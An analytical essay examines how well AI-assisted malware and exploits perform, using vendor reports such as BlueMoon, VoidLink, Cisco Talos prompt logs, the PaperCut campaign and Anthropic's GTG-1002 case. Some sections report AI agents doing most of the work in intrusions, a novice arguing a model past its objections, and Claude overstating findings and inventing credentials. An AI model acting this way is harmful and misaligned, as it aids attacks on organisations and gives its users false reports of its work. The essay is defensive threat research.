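Larson could fairly cite this to support her view that ordinary good practice is enough. An organisation that had moved all its computers to a current version of Windows was not vulnerable to the full chain. But prompt updating, the usual advice for browsers, did not help against the first two flaws, because the newest stable version of Chrome still had both in late August.

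### Bad AI code, haste or old parts

Larson attributes the kit's failings to AI. Her colleagues offered two other explanations in September, and each accounts for a particular weakness better than hers does.

BlueMoon's narrow range of targets seems to be due mostly to its Windows component, and probably has nothing to do with the AI-assisted work of August 2026. The component's compilation date (when a developer turned the source code into a runnable program) is in 2025, and Proofpoint saw no sign that anyone had forged it. Its researchers think that the kit's creator repackaged an existing Windows exploit, which would then be at least seven months older than the Chromium fix of 7 August. An LLM could have helped to write that exploit in 2025, but the signs of AI help that Proofpoint describes come from the browser part of the kit.

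Haste is a good explanation for the noisy last step. Kelly told Martin that the sloppiness probably reflected a race to use the exploit before the patch arrived. The groups set up the servers and web addresses for each campaign on the day it began or in the few days before. Arghire (2026), in *BlueMoon Exploit Kit Chains Recent Chrome, Windows Zero-Days*, likewise describes the deployments as opportunistic and rushed. The groups also had less reason than usual to be discreet. TechRadar's *Multiple hacking groups found using the same Chrome malware* explains that stealth normally helps attackers because it lets them use a flaw for longer. There would have been little point in spending a week making an exploit quieter if it was going to stop working in a week.

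Chinese groups behaved like this before AI could have been the cause. Proofpoint compares BlueMoon with earlier episodes, including attacks on Microsoft's Exchange email servers, in which several China-aligned groups began using the same exploit shortly before an expected patch. The best-known wave of Exchange attacks was in early 2021, well over a year before ChatGPT was released.

The strongest point in favour of Larson's explanation is that haste doesn't account for everything. Deleting comments takes minutes, and an experienced developer would know that the standard last step was conspicuous, while one who had used an LLM to do work beyond their own ability might not. AI and haste may also both have contributed, if the LLM produced a usable exploit so quickly that the groups could start attacking at once and never tidied it up. Nobody can tell which of these happened without knowing who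 the developer was.

How the groups used the kit gives some indication of which parts were bad. UNK_QuietRacket and UTA0565, whose campaigns took place within a week of TA412's first attack, each replaced the last step with their own. Cash and Lancaster found that UTA0565 left the core exploit logic unchanged, and they thought the group's campaigns were technically and operationally better than the others Volexity had seen. The noisy last step was therefore a default that a competent user could change, while several groups adopted the browser exploits, the part with the clearest signs of AI, without rewriting them. They may not have had time to rewrite them, but groups with their own malware and experienced staff would have had little use for exploits that usually failed.

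AI-assisted attacks needn't be noisy either. iTnews' *Attackers chain three Ivanti VPN zero-days for root access* describes an October break-in where the intruder wiped the traces, using tools that Volexity believed, with medium confidence, were built with help from LLMs.

### A rare capability at a lower price

In contrast to Larson's claim, Proofpoint's report on BlueMoon suggests that AI agents may be making exploits cheaper and easier for attackers to develop. Its researchers wrote that complete, working Chrome exploit chains had historically been rare and valuable. BlueMoon's developer made one quickly, and several groups were using it within days.

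Browser exploit kits were common among ordinary criminals in the days of Internet Explorer and the Flash and Java plug-ins, according to IlSoftware.it, until sandboxes and automatic updates made a reliable chain of exploits much harder to build. Single flaws in Chrome are still a regular problem, and the second V8 flaw was the seventh Chrome flaw that Google had fixed in 2026 after attackers exploited it. An attacker who wants to take over the whole computer has to combine such a flaw with others, which is the hard part. Open-source software is especially exposed to an easier approach, building exploits from its public fixes. Kelly noted that people on Twitter were already using AI to build working exploits from Chromium's fixes.

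This reading has weaknesses too. It assumes that AI did much of the work, which Proofpoint did not prove. Kelly called exploit development within four weeks rare, but a skilled human team could have managed it. The kit also can't have been entirely easy to develop or obtain, since it included an exploit for an unpatched Windows flaw that somebody had been able to exploit since 2025. The known users were already established, as TA412 has spied for years and the others had their own malware and servers. The clearest sign of a lower barrier would be unskilled criminals using exploit chains of this kind. Proofpoint only predicted that BlueMoon would spread to financially motivated attackers.

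The known scale of the attacks also does not settle how effective the kit was. Proofpoint directly observed fewer than 20 targeted organisations. Kelly believed that the real number affected was much higher, and Volexity's researchers also thought that the full impact was far broader than the two companies had seen. Neither company has published a count of successful break-ins. A short list of targets is normal for espionage, where access to one aerospace company can justify the whole operation, so the small number is weak evidence that the kit failed.

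Larson and her colleagues also compare BlueMoon with different things. It was crude next to a chain that experts have spent months refining, and the abandoned notes and conspicuous last step are examples of the sloppiness she describes. But an expert's exploit for these two V8 flaws would have had to be ready before 3 September to be of much use against people who keep Chrome up to date. If Kelly is right that attackers seldom worked that fast before, the usual alternative to BlueMoon was an exploit that arrived after the patch. The groups that used BlueMoon in those six days were better off with it than with a quieter chain that came too late, even though it was noisy and worked on only some computers.

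## Errors in malware written with AI

Larson named two faults in AI-written malware: code that doesn't work, and comments that don't match what the program does. Broken code can end an attack, but mismatched comments may make no difference to the victim, because a computer ignores comments when it runs a program. Proofpoint does not appear to have published the samples she had in mind, but other security companies have analyzed a fair amount of malware that they believe AI helped to write.

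### How analysts recognise AI-written code

Malware rarely comes with a record of who or what wrote it, so analysts mostly infer this from its style. Symantec's *PureRAT*, a typical case, describes an attacker in Vietnam who emails fake job offers, perhaps hoping that people will open them on a work computer. The emails lead to PureRAT, which gives the attacker remote control of the machine. In one of the scripts that install it, almost every step had a detailed comment in Vietnamese. Another version of the script contained emojis, and a third program had numbered steps and a reminder of where to paste the malicious code.

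Symantec reasons that malware authors usually write few or no comments, while LLMs add comments explaining everything. It attributes the emojis to the social media posts in the models' training data. The reminder reads like a chatbot's reply to a customer, though people also leave notes to themselves. Symantec regards the attacker as one of the less skilled people now using AI to write tools, and the leftover instructions match Larson's description of attackers who don't clean up a model's output. But Symantec does not report that the scripts failed. The campaign was still running, and the attacker kept producing new variants.

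Lindsay Kaye, who runs threat intelligence at HUMAN Security, looks for much the same signs. She told Zorz (2026), in *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope*, that uniform comments on every function are good practice in ordinary software but out of character for a malware author. She also notices log messages that are well spelled and all have the same structure. In advertising fraud, her speciality, another clue is resemblance. Campaigns that once involved tens of apps now involve hundreds, and they look mass-produced.

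Kaye cautioned that not all code with these features comes from AI. Sample code from the internet still turns up in malware with its original placeholder names, and it looks the same whether a person copied it or an LLM supplied it. She added that, as far as she knew, she had not reverse-engineered any malware in her current job that was written entirely by AI.

Many of the signs are also lost before an analyst sees the program, because compiling source code into a runnable program removes the comments. Messages that the program displays or logs can remain. The security company Zscaler found emojis in two compiled programs that an Iran-linked group used against Iraqi officials, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Iranian Cyber Threat Actor Targets Iraqi Government Officials in AI-Powered Campaign*. The researchers thought this "strongly suggests" the use of generative AI, but it is weak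 evidence by itself because a person can type an emoji too.

Analysts were already discussing heavily commented scripts two years ago. *Agentic Malware* (Wüest, 2025) lists one from April 2024 that the group TA547 used to load Rhadamanthys, a program that steals passwords. Models have improved a lot since then, but analysts still rely on much the same clues.

First impressions of AI involvement in attacks are often wrong. *Fake AI, real malware* reviews a year of customer cases at the security company Sophos, up to June 2026. Sophos staff had tagged 86 cases for AI involvement of any kind, but only 34 of those tags were correct. In 25 of the other cases, legitimate AI tools for developers had set off an alarm, and in 27 an AI-related keyword had appeared by chance. Sophos then added four cases its analysts had found by other means. Of the resulting 38, 35 involved attackers abusing AI products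 and brands, mostly with fake installers. In the other three, attackers had used AI as a tool, or possibly had.

### Misleading comments in working code

The closest published match to Larson's second fault is a script that IBM's investigators found on a server during a ransomware attack in early 2026 and named Slopoly. According to IBM X-Force's *A Slopoly start to AI-enhanced ransomware attacks*, the script's comments describe it as "polymorphic", a term for malware that changes its own code to escape detection, but Slopoly can't do that. It also contains an unused function, and IBM's researchers called the script "mediocre at best".

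Slopoly was still a fully functional backdoor, a program that lets an intruder return to a computer and give it commands. Hive0163, a criminal group known for the Interlock ransomware, used it to keep access to the server for more than a week. It is hard to judge how much Slopoly contributed to the attack. The group had other backdoors in the same network and installed Slopoly late in the attack, which made IBM's researchers suspect that the group was testing it under live conditions. The researchers could not recover the commands that the group ran through it. They reported no sign that the inflated comment hindered the attackers.

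A more serious case came to light in May 2026. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes well-known criminals planning a mass attack with an exploit for a previously unknown flaw. The flaw, in a popular open-source, web-based tool for administering computers that Google did not name, let an attacker with a valid username and password skip the second security check. Google has high confidence that an AI model helped find the flaw and write the exploit, the first such case it had identified. It doesn't believe the model was its own Gemini.

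Google based that judgement on the exploit's structure and content. The script had textbook formatting, detailed help menus and many explanatory notes of the kind found in teaching material. One note rated the flaw's severity on CVSS, the industry's standard scale from 0 to 10. Google calls the score hallucinated, meaning the model made it up.

An invented score in the exploit's explanatory text is a good example of unchecked AI output, because anyone who knew the field and read the file would have had reason to delete it. That text has no part in the attack, so the score did not harm the exploit. Google and the tool's maker treated the exploit as a real danger, and Google told the maker about the flaw before the planned campaign. Google believes its early discovery "may have prevented" the exploit's use.

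SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) also reports that errors in the criminals' implementation probably interfered with successful use of the exploit. That would support Larson's claim, but Google doesn't mention the errors in its own description of the episode, and SiliconANGLE doesn't explain what they were or whether AI caused them. The mass attack did not go ahead as planned, so nobody knows how well the exploit would have worked.

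The type of flaw suggests that AI was useful to the criminals. It was a contradiction in the program's logic, and Google notes that conventional scanning tools tend to miss such flaws because the code appears correct. LLMs are better at detecting when one part of a program defeats the purpose of another. Google does not say whether the criminals could have found the flaw without help.

Untidy code may matter less to criminals of this kind. John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's group, said in Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* that extortionists must keep changing targets, so they struggle to exploit an unknown flaw for long. Their best option is to use it quickly on many victims. An attacker with that plan gains little from polishing the code.

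Google's report also covers two malware programs, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, in which useless code was probably intentional. Russia-linked attackers have used both against Ukrainian organisations. Each contains large amounts of AI-written code that carries out no part of the attack. LONGSTREAM, which downloads further malware, checks 32 times whether the computer's clock is on daylight saving time. According to Google, the attackers wanted to hide the malicious code among ordinary-looking administrative tasks.

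Comments in CANFAIL label certain blocks of code as unused, and Google infers that the attackers had asked the model for filler. An analyst who didn't know the filler was deliberate might have taken both programs for AI slop. Leaving the comments in was careless, though, because they reveal the camouflage to anyone who reads the source. Google has not said how often the filler fooled security software.

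### Ransomware that can't restore files

Ransomware provides better examples of outright failure. Criminals normally use it to encrypt a victim's files, then sell the means to unlock them. Check Point Research's *VECT* (2026) examines a ransomware product of the same name, which its makers offer to other criminals and first advertised on a Russian-language forum in December 2025. The product handles small files properly, but in any file above 128 kilobytes, which covers most of what a company would care about, it destroys information needed to undo the encryption. The criminals can't restore such a file even if the victim pays.

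Check Point's researchers found the same fault in the versions for Windows, Linux and servers that host virtual machines. An older copy also had it, so the makers had released a new version without fixing it. Several other features do nothing. The versions for Linux and for virtual machines accept a choice of encryption speeds and then ignore it, and the Windows version has code for detecting analysts' tools that it never runs. The Linux version's code for disguising text cancels itself out. The researchers concluded that the makers knew what professional ransomware should include but struggled to build it.

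All this fits Larson's description of code that does "something completely different", but the link to AI is weak. It rests on a check that stops VECT from running on computers in certain former Soviet countries. VECT's list includes Ukraine, which most ransomware makers removed after the war began in 2022. Check Point's researchers theorized that either an LLM had written the check from outdated training data or the makers had reused old code. Neither theory explains the encryption fault. Programmers made mistakes with encryption long before LLMs existed, so the fault is not a sign of AI either.

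The evidence on Sicarii, another ransomware product with the same basic problem, is a little more direct. Sicarii creates a new key each time it runs, then discards the part needed to unlock the files. According to Computer Weekly, the security company Halcyon has "moderate confidence" that Sicarii's developers may have used AI tools, which could have contributed to the error. Both the inference from the code that they used AI and the link between AI and the error are uncertain.

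Sophos found a third possible example in an attack where the intruder broke in through a remote-access device. The ransomware encrypted its own ransom note, so the victim could not read the demand. The intruder had been competent up to that point, and some of the earlier scripts had the wordy, uniform comments that analysts associate with LLMs. Sophos suggested that the attacker may have had the ransomware generated on demand, but it called the evidence circumstantial and warned against treating it as proof that AI wrote the program.

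These failures also affect attackers and victims differently. Cynthia Kaiser of Halcyon advised victims not to pay for Sicarii because they would get nothing useful back, and criminals whose customers learn this will earn less. But the victims lose files that working ransomware might have returned. VECT's ransom note also threatens to publish stolen data, so its users can still demand money after the files are gone. In April 2026 its website listed only two victims, which may mean it was doing badly, though such sites tend to leave out victims who pay. VECT and Sicarii are probably "less effective" if that means less profitable, but not if it means less harmful.

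### Malware that analysts rated highly

In December 2025, Check Point's researchers found unfamiliar malware for Linux, the operating system that runs most cloud servers. Their first report, *VoidLink*, credited the malware's "developers" with a high level of technical expertise, strong command of several programming languages and deep knowledge of operating systems. The researchers initially thought a coordinated team had probably spent months on it.

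They soon had to revise this. In January, a second report with the same main title, Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026), concluded that AI had written almost all of the malware, probably under one person's direction. Until then, most of the solid evidence of AI-written malware had involved inexperienced attackers or programs that largely duplicated existing open-source tools.

VoidLink's developer revealed the use of AI through a mistake in operational security, not through errors in the code. The mistake exposed the project's internal documents, including plans, schedules and coding standards. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) reports that the source code followed these plans so closely that there was little doubt an AI agent had written it. The agent produced more than 88,000 lines of working code in under a week, while the developer directed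 and reviewed the work. Check Point estimates that the same work would have taken three human teams 30 weeks.

VoidLink is a counterexample to the idea that AI-written malware is generally poor, but it is consistent with Larson's remark that AI is "only as good as its operator". VoidLink's developer had deep security knowledge and checked the results. On criminal forums, by contrast, Check Point's researchers mostly saw people asking a model for malware as if they were typing into a search engine. The researchers praised VoidLink's engineering, which does not show that it was used in successful attacks.

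Sophos has even firmer evidence of AI authorship in one of its cases, because it recovered the malware's development history from a public code repository. The attacker had broken into a financial company and installed a remote-control program that took its orders through the workplace chat service Slack. The repository showed that a human account and an account named "claude" had added to the program over several days, with Anthropic's Claude working as a coding agent. The program worked on a device that Sophos wasn't monitoring. When the attacker moved to monitored computers, Sophos' software flagged the program on arrival because of its behaviour, not because of sloppy code.

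Established state hackers have also used AI-written malware in real attacks. TechRadar's *More AI malware has been found* reports that KONNI, a North Korean group more than a decade old, sent convincing lures to software developers who work with cryptocurrency. Those who fell for them installed a backdoor that gave the group access to their computers. Check Point's researchers attributed the backdoor to AI, and thought that AI had helped KONNI work faster and adapt its tools more easily but had not given it new techniques.

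### Which programs analysts get to count

These cases can't show how often AI-written malware fails, because analysts find some kinds much more easily than others. Analysts would still think a skilled team had made VoidLink if its developer had been more careful with the documents. Dave Bittner objected to Larson that people notice only the bad computer effects in films. His objection applies especially to code, because the signs that AI wrote it, such as leftover instructions, are often signs of carelessness too.

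An invented example shows how much this can distort the picture. Suppose criminals have made 1,000 malicious programs with AI. Careless criminals made 200, of which 60% don't work, and careful ones made 800, of which 5% don't work. Analysts recognise the use of AI in 90% of the careless group's programs but only 10% of the careful group's.

| | Careless | Careful | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs made with AI | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
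| Of these, programs that fail | 120 | 40 | 160 (16%) |
| Programs recognised as AI-made | 180 | 80 | 260 |
| Of these, programs that fail | 108 | 4 | 112 (43%) |

Analysts who studied the recognised programs would conclude that 43% of AI-written malware fails, when the true figure is 16%. They would also mistake the other 740 programs for human work, and only 48 of those fail. If the example also included 1,000 programs that people wrote without AI, and 16% of these failed too, about 12% of all the programs that look human-made would fail. AI would seem to make malware more than three times as likely to fail, although in this example it makes no difference.

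No one knows what share of AI-written malware is recognized as such, but several analysts believe they are missing a lot of competent work. Hultquist told reporters that for every previously unknown flaw his group could trace to AI, there were "probably many more out there". Check Point's researchers wrote that the more capable attackers leave far fewer traces on forums. IBM's researchers expect AI-written malware to become harder to spot, especially in compiled programs.

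A second bias works in the other direction. A program that crashes as soon as it starts steals nothing, so the intended victim has no reason to call in investigators, and the failure may never appear in a report. Attackers who test their tools also throw away some failures before anyone else sees them. If analysts in the example obtained only a quarter of the failing programs, they would have 28 failures among 176 recognised programs, or 16%. This is the correct rate only because two large errors happen to cancel out.

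Which of these biases is stronger depends on how a company gets its samples. Investigators at IBM and Sophos often arrive after a break-in, so they mainly see attacks that at least partly worked. Proofpoint intercepts attachments before anyone opens them, so it can collect broken malware that would never have led to an investigation. It is therefore quite believable that Larson's team "frequently" finds such malware. Her impression could be accurate for malware that arrives by email but not for malware that gets into networks.

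Calculating a fair failure rate would require a set of programs that analysts had identified as AI-made by some means other than their quality. Sophos' development history and VoidLink's exposed plans provide this kind of evidence, though each came from an attacker who had left something in the open. *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* (Biasini, 2026) uses another source, the prompt logs that Cisco's Talos researchers collected from attackers' computers.

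## What attackers' own AI records show

AI chat and coding tools often keep a prompt log, a record of what the user typed. A log shows whether an attacker used AI, which malware analysts usually have to guess. It also shows what the attacker asked for, which answers they questioned and what they did when something broke. Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the networking company Cisco, published a study of such logs and related files in August 2026. The logs and files came from computers running coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini.

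The researchers found the files because attackers had accidentally exposed them online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*. The files therefore probably overrepresent careless attackers, although they include those attackers' good AI-assisted work as well as the bad.

Cisco Talos concluded that an attacker's existing skill largely determines how much AI can help them. Unskilled attackers could build projects that technically worked, but they struggled to improve or update them. Skilled attackers built highly effective attack platforms. This is close to Larson's remark that AI is "only as good as its operator", though several individual cases fit it less well.

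### Three attackers who depended on AI

One was a novice who wanted a tool for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a server with traffic from many devices until it stops responding. The novice left all the programming to the model and asked questions that showed little understanding of the result. When the first version was ready, they complained that the hijacked devices were not connecting properly and that the program was too big for the server, and they gave very basic instructions for fixing it. Later the model's replies began to include objections to the work, and the novice had to keep arguing to get faults repaired.

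By then the model had supplied the basic tool, and the novice seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions. Cisco Talos reported no attacks by the novice, but thought the novice could make money from the devices if they could get the model to keep helping. Judging by the prompts, the novice could not have built the tool alone.

The second attacker ran a bulk email operation meant to find out which of tens of millions of old addresses still worked by sending each one a message about a privacy policy change. One set of 20 million records apparently came from customers of BigBasket, an Indian online grocer, who had no connection with the company named in the message. AI was the main developer of the mailing platform and maintained its servers. The attacker often gave it only a goal, or an order such as "u do it".

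The platform worked badly in all five sessions the researchers recovered. Email providers check a digital signature to confirm that a message comes from the domain it names. Google's statistics showed that 0.0% of the mailer's messages passed this check, day after day, and Gmail eventually began to limit how much of its mail it accepted. The platform queued far more messages than it could deliver, and its monitoring pages froze or crashed. In a substantial share of the sessions, the AI was repairing faults its own earlier changes had caused.

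This case is a strong example of AI making an attack worse, as Larson claims, except that the mailer did check the output. They noticed figures that could not be right, including a report that all 2,050 messages sent had arrived, and told the AI to work out who had changed what. Cisco Talos rated the mailer as intermediate to advanced at running bulk email but novice to intermediate at software. The mailer could tell that something was wrong, but showed little interest in reading the code and relied on the AI to find the cause. Talos still judged that AI had significantly expanded what this person could do. It is unclear from the logs how many messages got through, or how well the mailer would have done with hired programmers.

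The third attacker, probably a French speaker, stole passwords and access keys from web servers that had a flaw called React2Shell. The attacker used AI to turn other people's published research on the flaw into an automated system. No conversations with the AI survive, only the tools, the stolen data and the attacker's standing instructions for the AI. The code mislabelled vulnerabilities, repeated sections of itself and included features that did not work as intended. Its method of recognising vulnerable servers was unreliable.

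These tools still collected a great deal. The thief's target list had 9,180 servers, and the recovered files contained data from 54 of them, about 0.6%. Many servers on such a list would not have had the flaw, so the low rate doesn't show how bad the code was. One folder held 3,048 files, and there were signs of an earlier haul of 286 gigabytes. The thief had also gathered 138 working accounts on commercial bulk-email services, which would be useful for spam or phishing.

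Credential theft can succeed despite bad code because each password or access key can be tested. The thief's system tried each one automatically and set aside those that failed. A wrong label in the code does little harm if a later test catches the resulting errors. TA4903's blank and mismatched emails reached recipients without a comparable check.

### Skilled operators

The operators of Hephaestus, a private attack toolkit, got far more out of AI. The toolkit could take an operation from the first survey of a target to lasting access without human action. It divided the work among more than a dozen AI agents with different roles and gave them 15 written playbooks. Over several months, the operators used it in multiple campaigns and broke into organisations, mostly in Southeast Asia. Cisco Talos doesn't report how many break-ins there were or how often attempts failed.

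The operators of Hephaestus used their skill to design a toolkit to run unattended, so they did not check each step either. This complicates the idea that attackers go wrong because they don't check what AI produces. The novice with the hijacked televisions had no such system and knew too little to judge the model's work.

Two people who used AI to look for software flaws are a closer comparison because they had much the same goal. Many companies run bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. One user, apparently a legitimate researcher, gave the AI a strict procedure, a list of permitted targets and the payment for each kind of flaw, and produced more than 40 documented findings. Another user, whose intentions were less clear, asked for critical bugs of every kind at once, told the model to be creative and grew frustrated with the results. The researchers who examined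 these records expect reports from people like the second user to be mostly worthless and to pile up in the inboxes of companies that run bounty programmes.

These contrasts support the finding on skill, but they are an interpretation of selected cases. The researchers judged an attacker's skill partly from the same files that showed how the project had gone, so someone whose project went badly was likely to look unskilled. Attackers could also be more skilled in one area than in another. The mailer knew a lot about email and little about software, and the credential thief was better at running break-ins than at writing the code for them.

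Another report by Cisco Talos places more emphasis on how AI helps people who lack expertise. It covers UAT-10147, a Chinese-speaking crime group that breaks into web servers to steal data and manipulate search results. The group had a list of about 170,000 web addresses to attack. It used AI to write guides and scripts, troubleshoot problems and test whether an exploit worked. The researchers concluded that using AI this way reduces the expertise attackers traditionally needed for advanced work after a break-in.

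### Testing in place of understanding

An attacker who can't tell by reading code whether it works can run it to find out. If AI also makes new versions easy to produce, the attacker loses little by throwing most of them away.

Rapid7's *From a Single Alert to 1,000 Files* (2026) describes a server where attackers seem to have worked like this. The security company traced an alert from a customer's computer to the server in mid-2026, found it open to anyone on the internet and recovered 1,048 files. They included 453 shortcut files made to look like ordinary documents, many of them produced in bulk, and 236 tests of ways to disguise a file's name. One kit had 59 variants of a single published technique. The instructions were to try them one after another and move on from any that did nothing.

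Rapid7 inferred the use of AI largely from style, such as emojis and neatly structured instructions, which is no better as evidence here than it is for malware. In the instructions for the 59 variants, the writer asks the reader to report which ones worked, so that the writer can add them to the attackers' software. This is stronger evidence because it sounds like an AI model's reply to its user, although one human developer might write the same to another.

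Over about five and a half days in June, the server logged 2,441 apparent attempts to run malicious programs. Of these, 2,384 (97.7%) involved a single file that posed as a Mexican identity record. Victims reached the file through a counterfeit government website, which Rapid7 called convincing even though it thought AI had written some of the site's code. The company says it did not confirm that any of these attempts infected a victim's computer.

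An analyst who graded the 1,048 files would have found many experiments and some certain failures, because the attackers kept both. The files' average quality would have been a poor guide to the campaign, which relied almost entirely on one lure. Proofpoint sees only what attackers send, so its sample contains fewer discarded tests. But attackers can also test by sending, and Proofpoint would then see the failures along with the successes.

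Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts*, published on 9 September 2026, shows attackers using the same approach on real victims. PaperCut is software that organisations use to manage printing. Blackpoint stopped an attack on a PaperCut server and traced it to another exposed directory, which held the attackers' code, target lists and working notes. Several of the notes refer to "the user" as an AI assistant would, recording what the user asked for and when the user interrupted a scan. The notes do not identify the model.

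The project went from research to mass attack in about a day. On 31 August the attackers were still comparing versions of PaperCut to understand two recently disclosed flaws. By 1 September their software had 517 targets. It could handle 200 at a time and retry the unfinished ones for up to 100 rounds, while keeping the results that had already succeeded.

A great many attempts failed. One file from 1 September sorts 291 failed targets by cause:

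| What went wrong | Targets |
|---|---|
| The attack ran to its last step but the expected result never appeared | 161 |
| The attackers' code ran but could not create an administrator account | 60 |
| The server rejected a change to its settings | 56 |
| The connection timed out | 12 |
| Other causes | 2 |

Sorting the failures let the attackers fix one cause at a time. After one correction, the attack worked on eight more targets. Some faults were in the attackers' own software. One repair was lost when they added a new feature and had to be restored during a later review. One of the software's tests counted an attack as successful before it had succeeded. By 3 September, the notes listed 398 active targets of one type, of which 367 were failed or incomplete. A review that day also found 58 successful break-ins missing from earlier lists, including 27 in which every planned stage was complete.

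The faulty success test is the kind of error Larson has in mind, but the attackers, their AI or both caught it. Blackpoint Cyber does not present the campaign as fully autonomous. Ordinary scripts did the repetitive work, and nothing in the files shows a model choosing targets and breaking into them with no human involved. The AI seems to have helped mainly when something unexpected went wrong and someone had to decide whether to change the code, try again or give up.

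Attackers can tolerate errors because they can retry. If each attempt independently has a chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An attack that works 5% of the time has a better than even chance of succeeding within 14 attempts, and a 99.4% chance within 100. In practice, attempts on the same server are not independent. Code that fails because the server runs the wrong operating system will fail every time. Repetition alone therefore helps less than the formula predicts, and the PaperCut attackers gained most when they changed something between rounds.

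Each retry also gives the target's security software another chance to raise an alarm, and such software did block some of the PaperCut attackers' tools. Larson's objection to noisy attacks applies fully to an organisation that has someone watching for alerts, but much less to the neglected servers that make up a good part of any list of hundreds, where nobody may read them. An attacker who needs one particular victim can't count on such neglect, but these attackers were not after anyone in particular.

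### Notes and passwords left in the open

The records support Larson's claim most strongly on operational security. Researchers obtained the prompt logs, the lure server, the PaperCut project and UAT-10147's files because attackers had left them where outsiders could find them.

AI tools make this kind of mistake more damaging because they write so much down. The PaperCut notes listed which targets had failed, why, and what the attackers planned to do next. One of UAT-10147's AI-written guides included details of a break-in then under way at a real organisation. On the lure server, Rapid7 found a presentation, probably generated with AI, that explained the attackers' control panel and gave its address and login details. The attackers appeared not to have changed the panel's default password.

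However, attackers left servers open and passwords unchanged long before LLMs, and none of these companies compares how often AI users and other attackers do so. The discoveries also came late. Rapid7 began its investigation after someone had run a malicious file, and Blackpoint found the PaperCut project after its software had been attacking hundreds of servers for days. Such exposure helps defenders stop the next attack and may help police find the attacker, but it does little for the organisations the attacker has already reached.

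### Anthropic's study of 832 accounts

A company that runs an AI model can read its users' prompts without needing access to an exposed server. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with sufficiently detailed information about the activity, then matched 13,873 observed actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques. The account holders most often used AI to prepare for attacks. Of the 832 account holders, 560 used it to develop malware, but only 54 used it to move between computers inside a victim's network.

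The researchers gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which combines the threat the person posed, the model's contribution to the harm they wanted to do, and the harm that resulted or could have. The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. The researchers saw a shift towards work inside networks that attackers had already entered, but they accept that better detection may also have contributed to the rise.

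Guru and colleagues describe the scores behind these figures as a measure of how concerning a case is, and say explicitly that they do not predict whether an attack will work. A conventional formula multiplies threat, vulnerability and impact, so the risk is zero if any of the three is zero. The researchers add their components instead, so that the score would stay useful when one part was missing or unclear. Someone who builds working malware and, as far as anyone knows, never uses it can therefore still score highly. The share of worrying accounts could have risen from 33% to 56% even if all of the attacks had failed.

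Most of the accounts above the line were probably only slightly above it. Verizon, the American telecoms company, used eleven months of the same data in its annual report on data breaches. A summary on a personal blog, jcmunera, says fewer than 1% of the 793 people covered rated high or critical. TechTarget reports that fewer than 2.5% of the AI-assisted actions involved uncommon techniques. On this evidence, AI mainly helped attackers do familiar things.

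The study's most direct evidence against the idea that skill decides the result is a weak correlation (r = 0.28) between technical sophistication and the rest of the score. The researchers took sophistication out of the score first, so that they would not be comparing it with itself. Differences in sophistication account for roughly 8% of the variation in what remained. The number of techniques a person used also varied little with skill. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled used about 16 on average and the most skilled about 20.

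This result doesn't show that skill hardly affects whether attacks work. The rest of the score includes the model's contribution, so an expert who needs less help from a model than a beginner does could score lower on that component while being more likely to succeed. The sample also contains only people whose activity was serious enough to get them banned and clear enough to analyse, which leaves out many of the clumsiest users and anyone who escaped notice. Correlations tend to shrink when a sample covers only part of the range, and they shrink further when one of the quantities is hard to measure. Skill is hard to measure here because the evidence is a person's use of an AI tool that may be doing the skilled work.

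Among the accounts that Anthropic caught, low skill was a poor predictor of low risk. The correlation counts against a cruder version of Larson's claim, that unskilled people with AI are nothing to worry about.

### GTG-1002

One account holder in the study, a group Anthropic calls GTG-1002, scored the maximum of 100. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. In September 2025 the company discovered that the group was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to spy on technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group stood out because the AI did most of the work. It used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of people whom Anthropic rated medium risk, and relied mainly on standard, freely available tools.

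Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work independently. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from surveying a network to attacking it. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and testing a way into a system, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and giving approval. At its busiest, the attackers' system made several requests a second, much faster than a person could.

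The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins, including at major technology companies and government agencies. In at least some cases, Claude stole passwords, searched databases and sorted what it found by intelligence value. The group then appears to have passed its access to other teams for longer operations.

Claude also frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made up data. Some credentials it reported as stolen did not work, and some supposedly critical discoveries were public information. Anthropic says that the group therefore had to check all of Claude's claimed results carefully, and that these errors remained an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

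An overreliant attacker who believed these overstated reports would have wasted time on worthless passwords and might have passed public documents to their superiors as secrets. GTG-1002 was well resourced and professionally run, and it had people review results before each major step. The errors made its work slower and less efficient, but it still reached important targets.

The campaign does not show whether AI made the group more or less effective overall. Anthropic has not said how many of the unsuccessful attacks failed because of Claude's mistakes, and there is no comparison with a human team attacking the same targets. The group may have accepted a lower success rate so that a few people could attack 30 organisations. Anthropic sells Claude and recommends it to defenders, so it has some reason to present the model as powerful. That makes its admission that Claude's results were often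 wrong more credible.

### The dispute over skill

Anthropic later took a firmer position in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). In a section headed "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers", it argues that AI has largely closed the gap in labour and tools between state-backed groups and individuals, and that intent now distinguishes them more than sophistication does. Cisco Talos had concluded a month earlier that skill largely determines what an attacker can achieve with AI.

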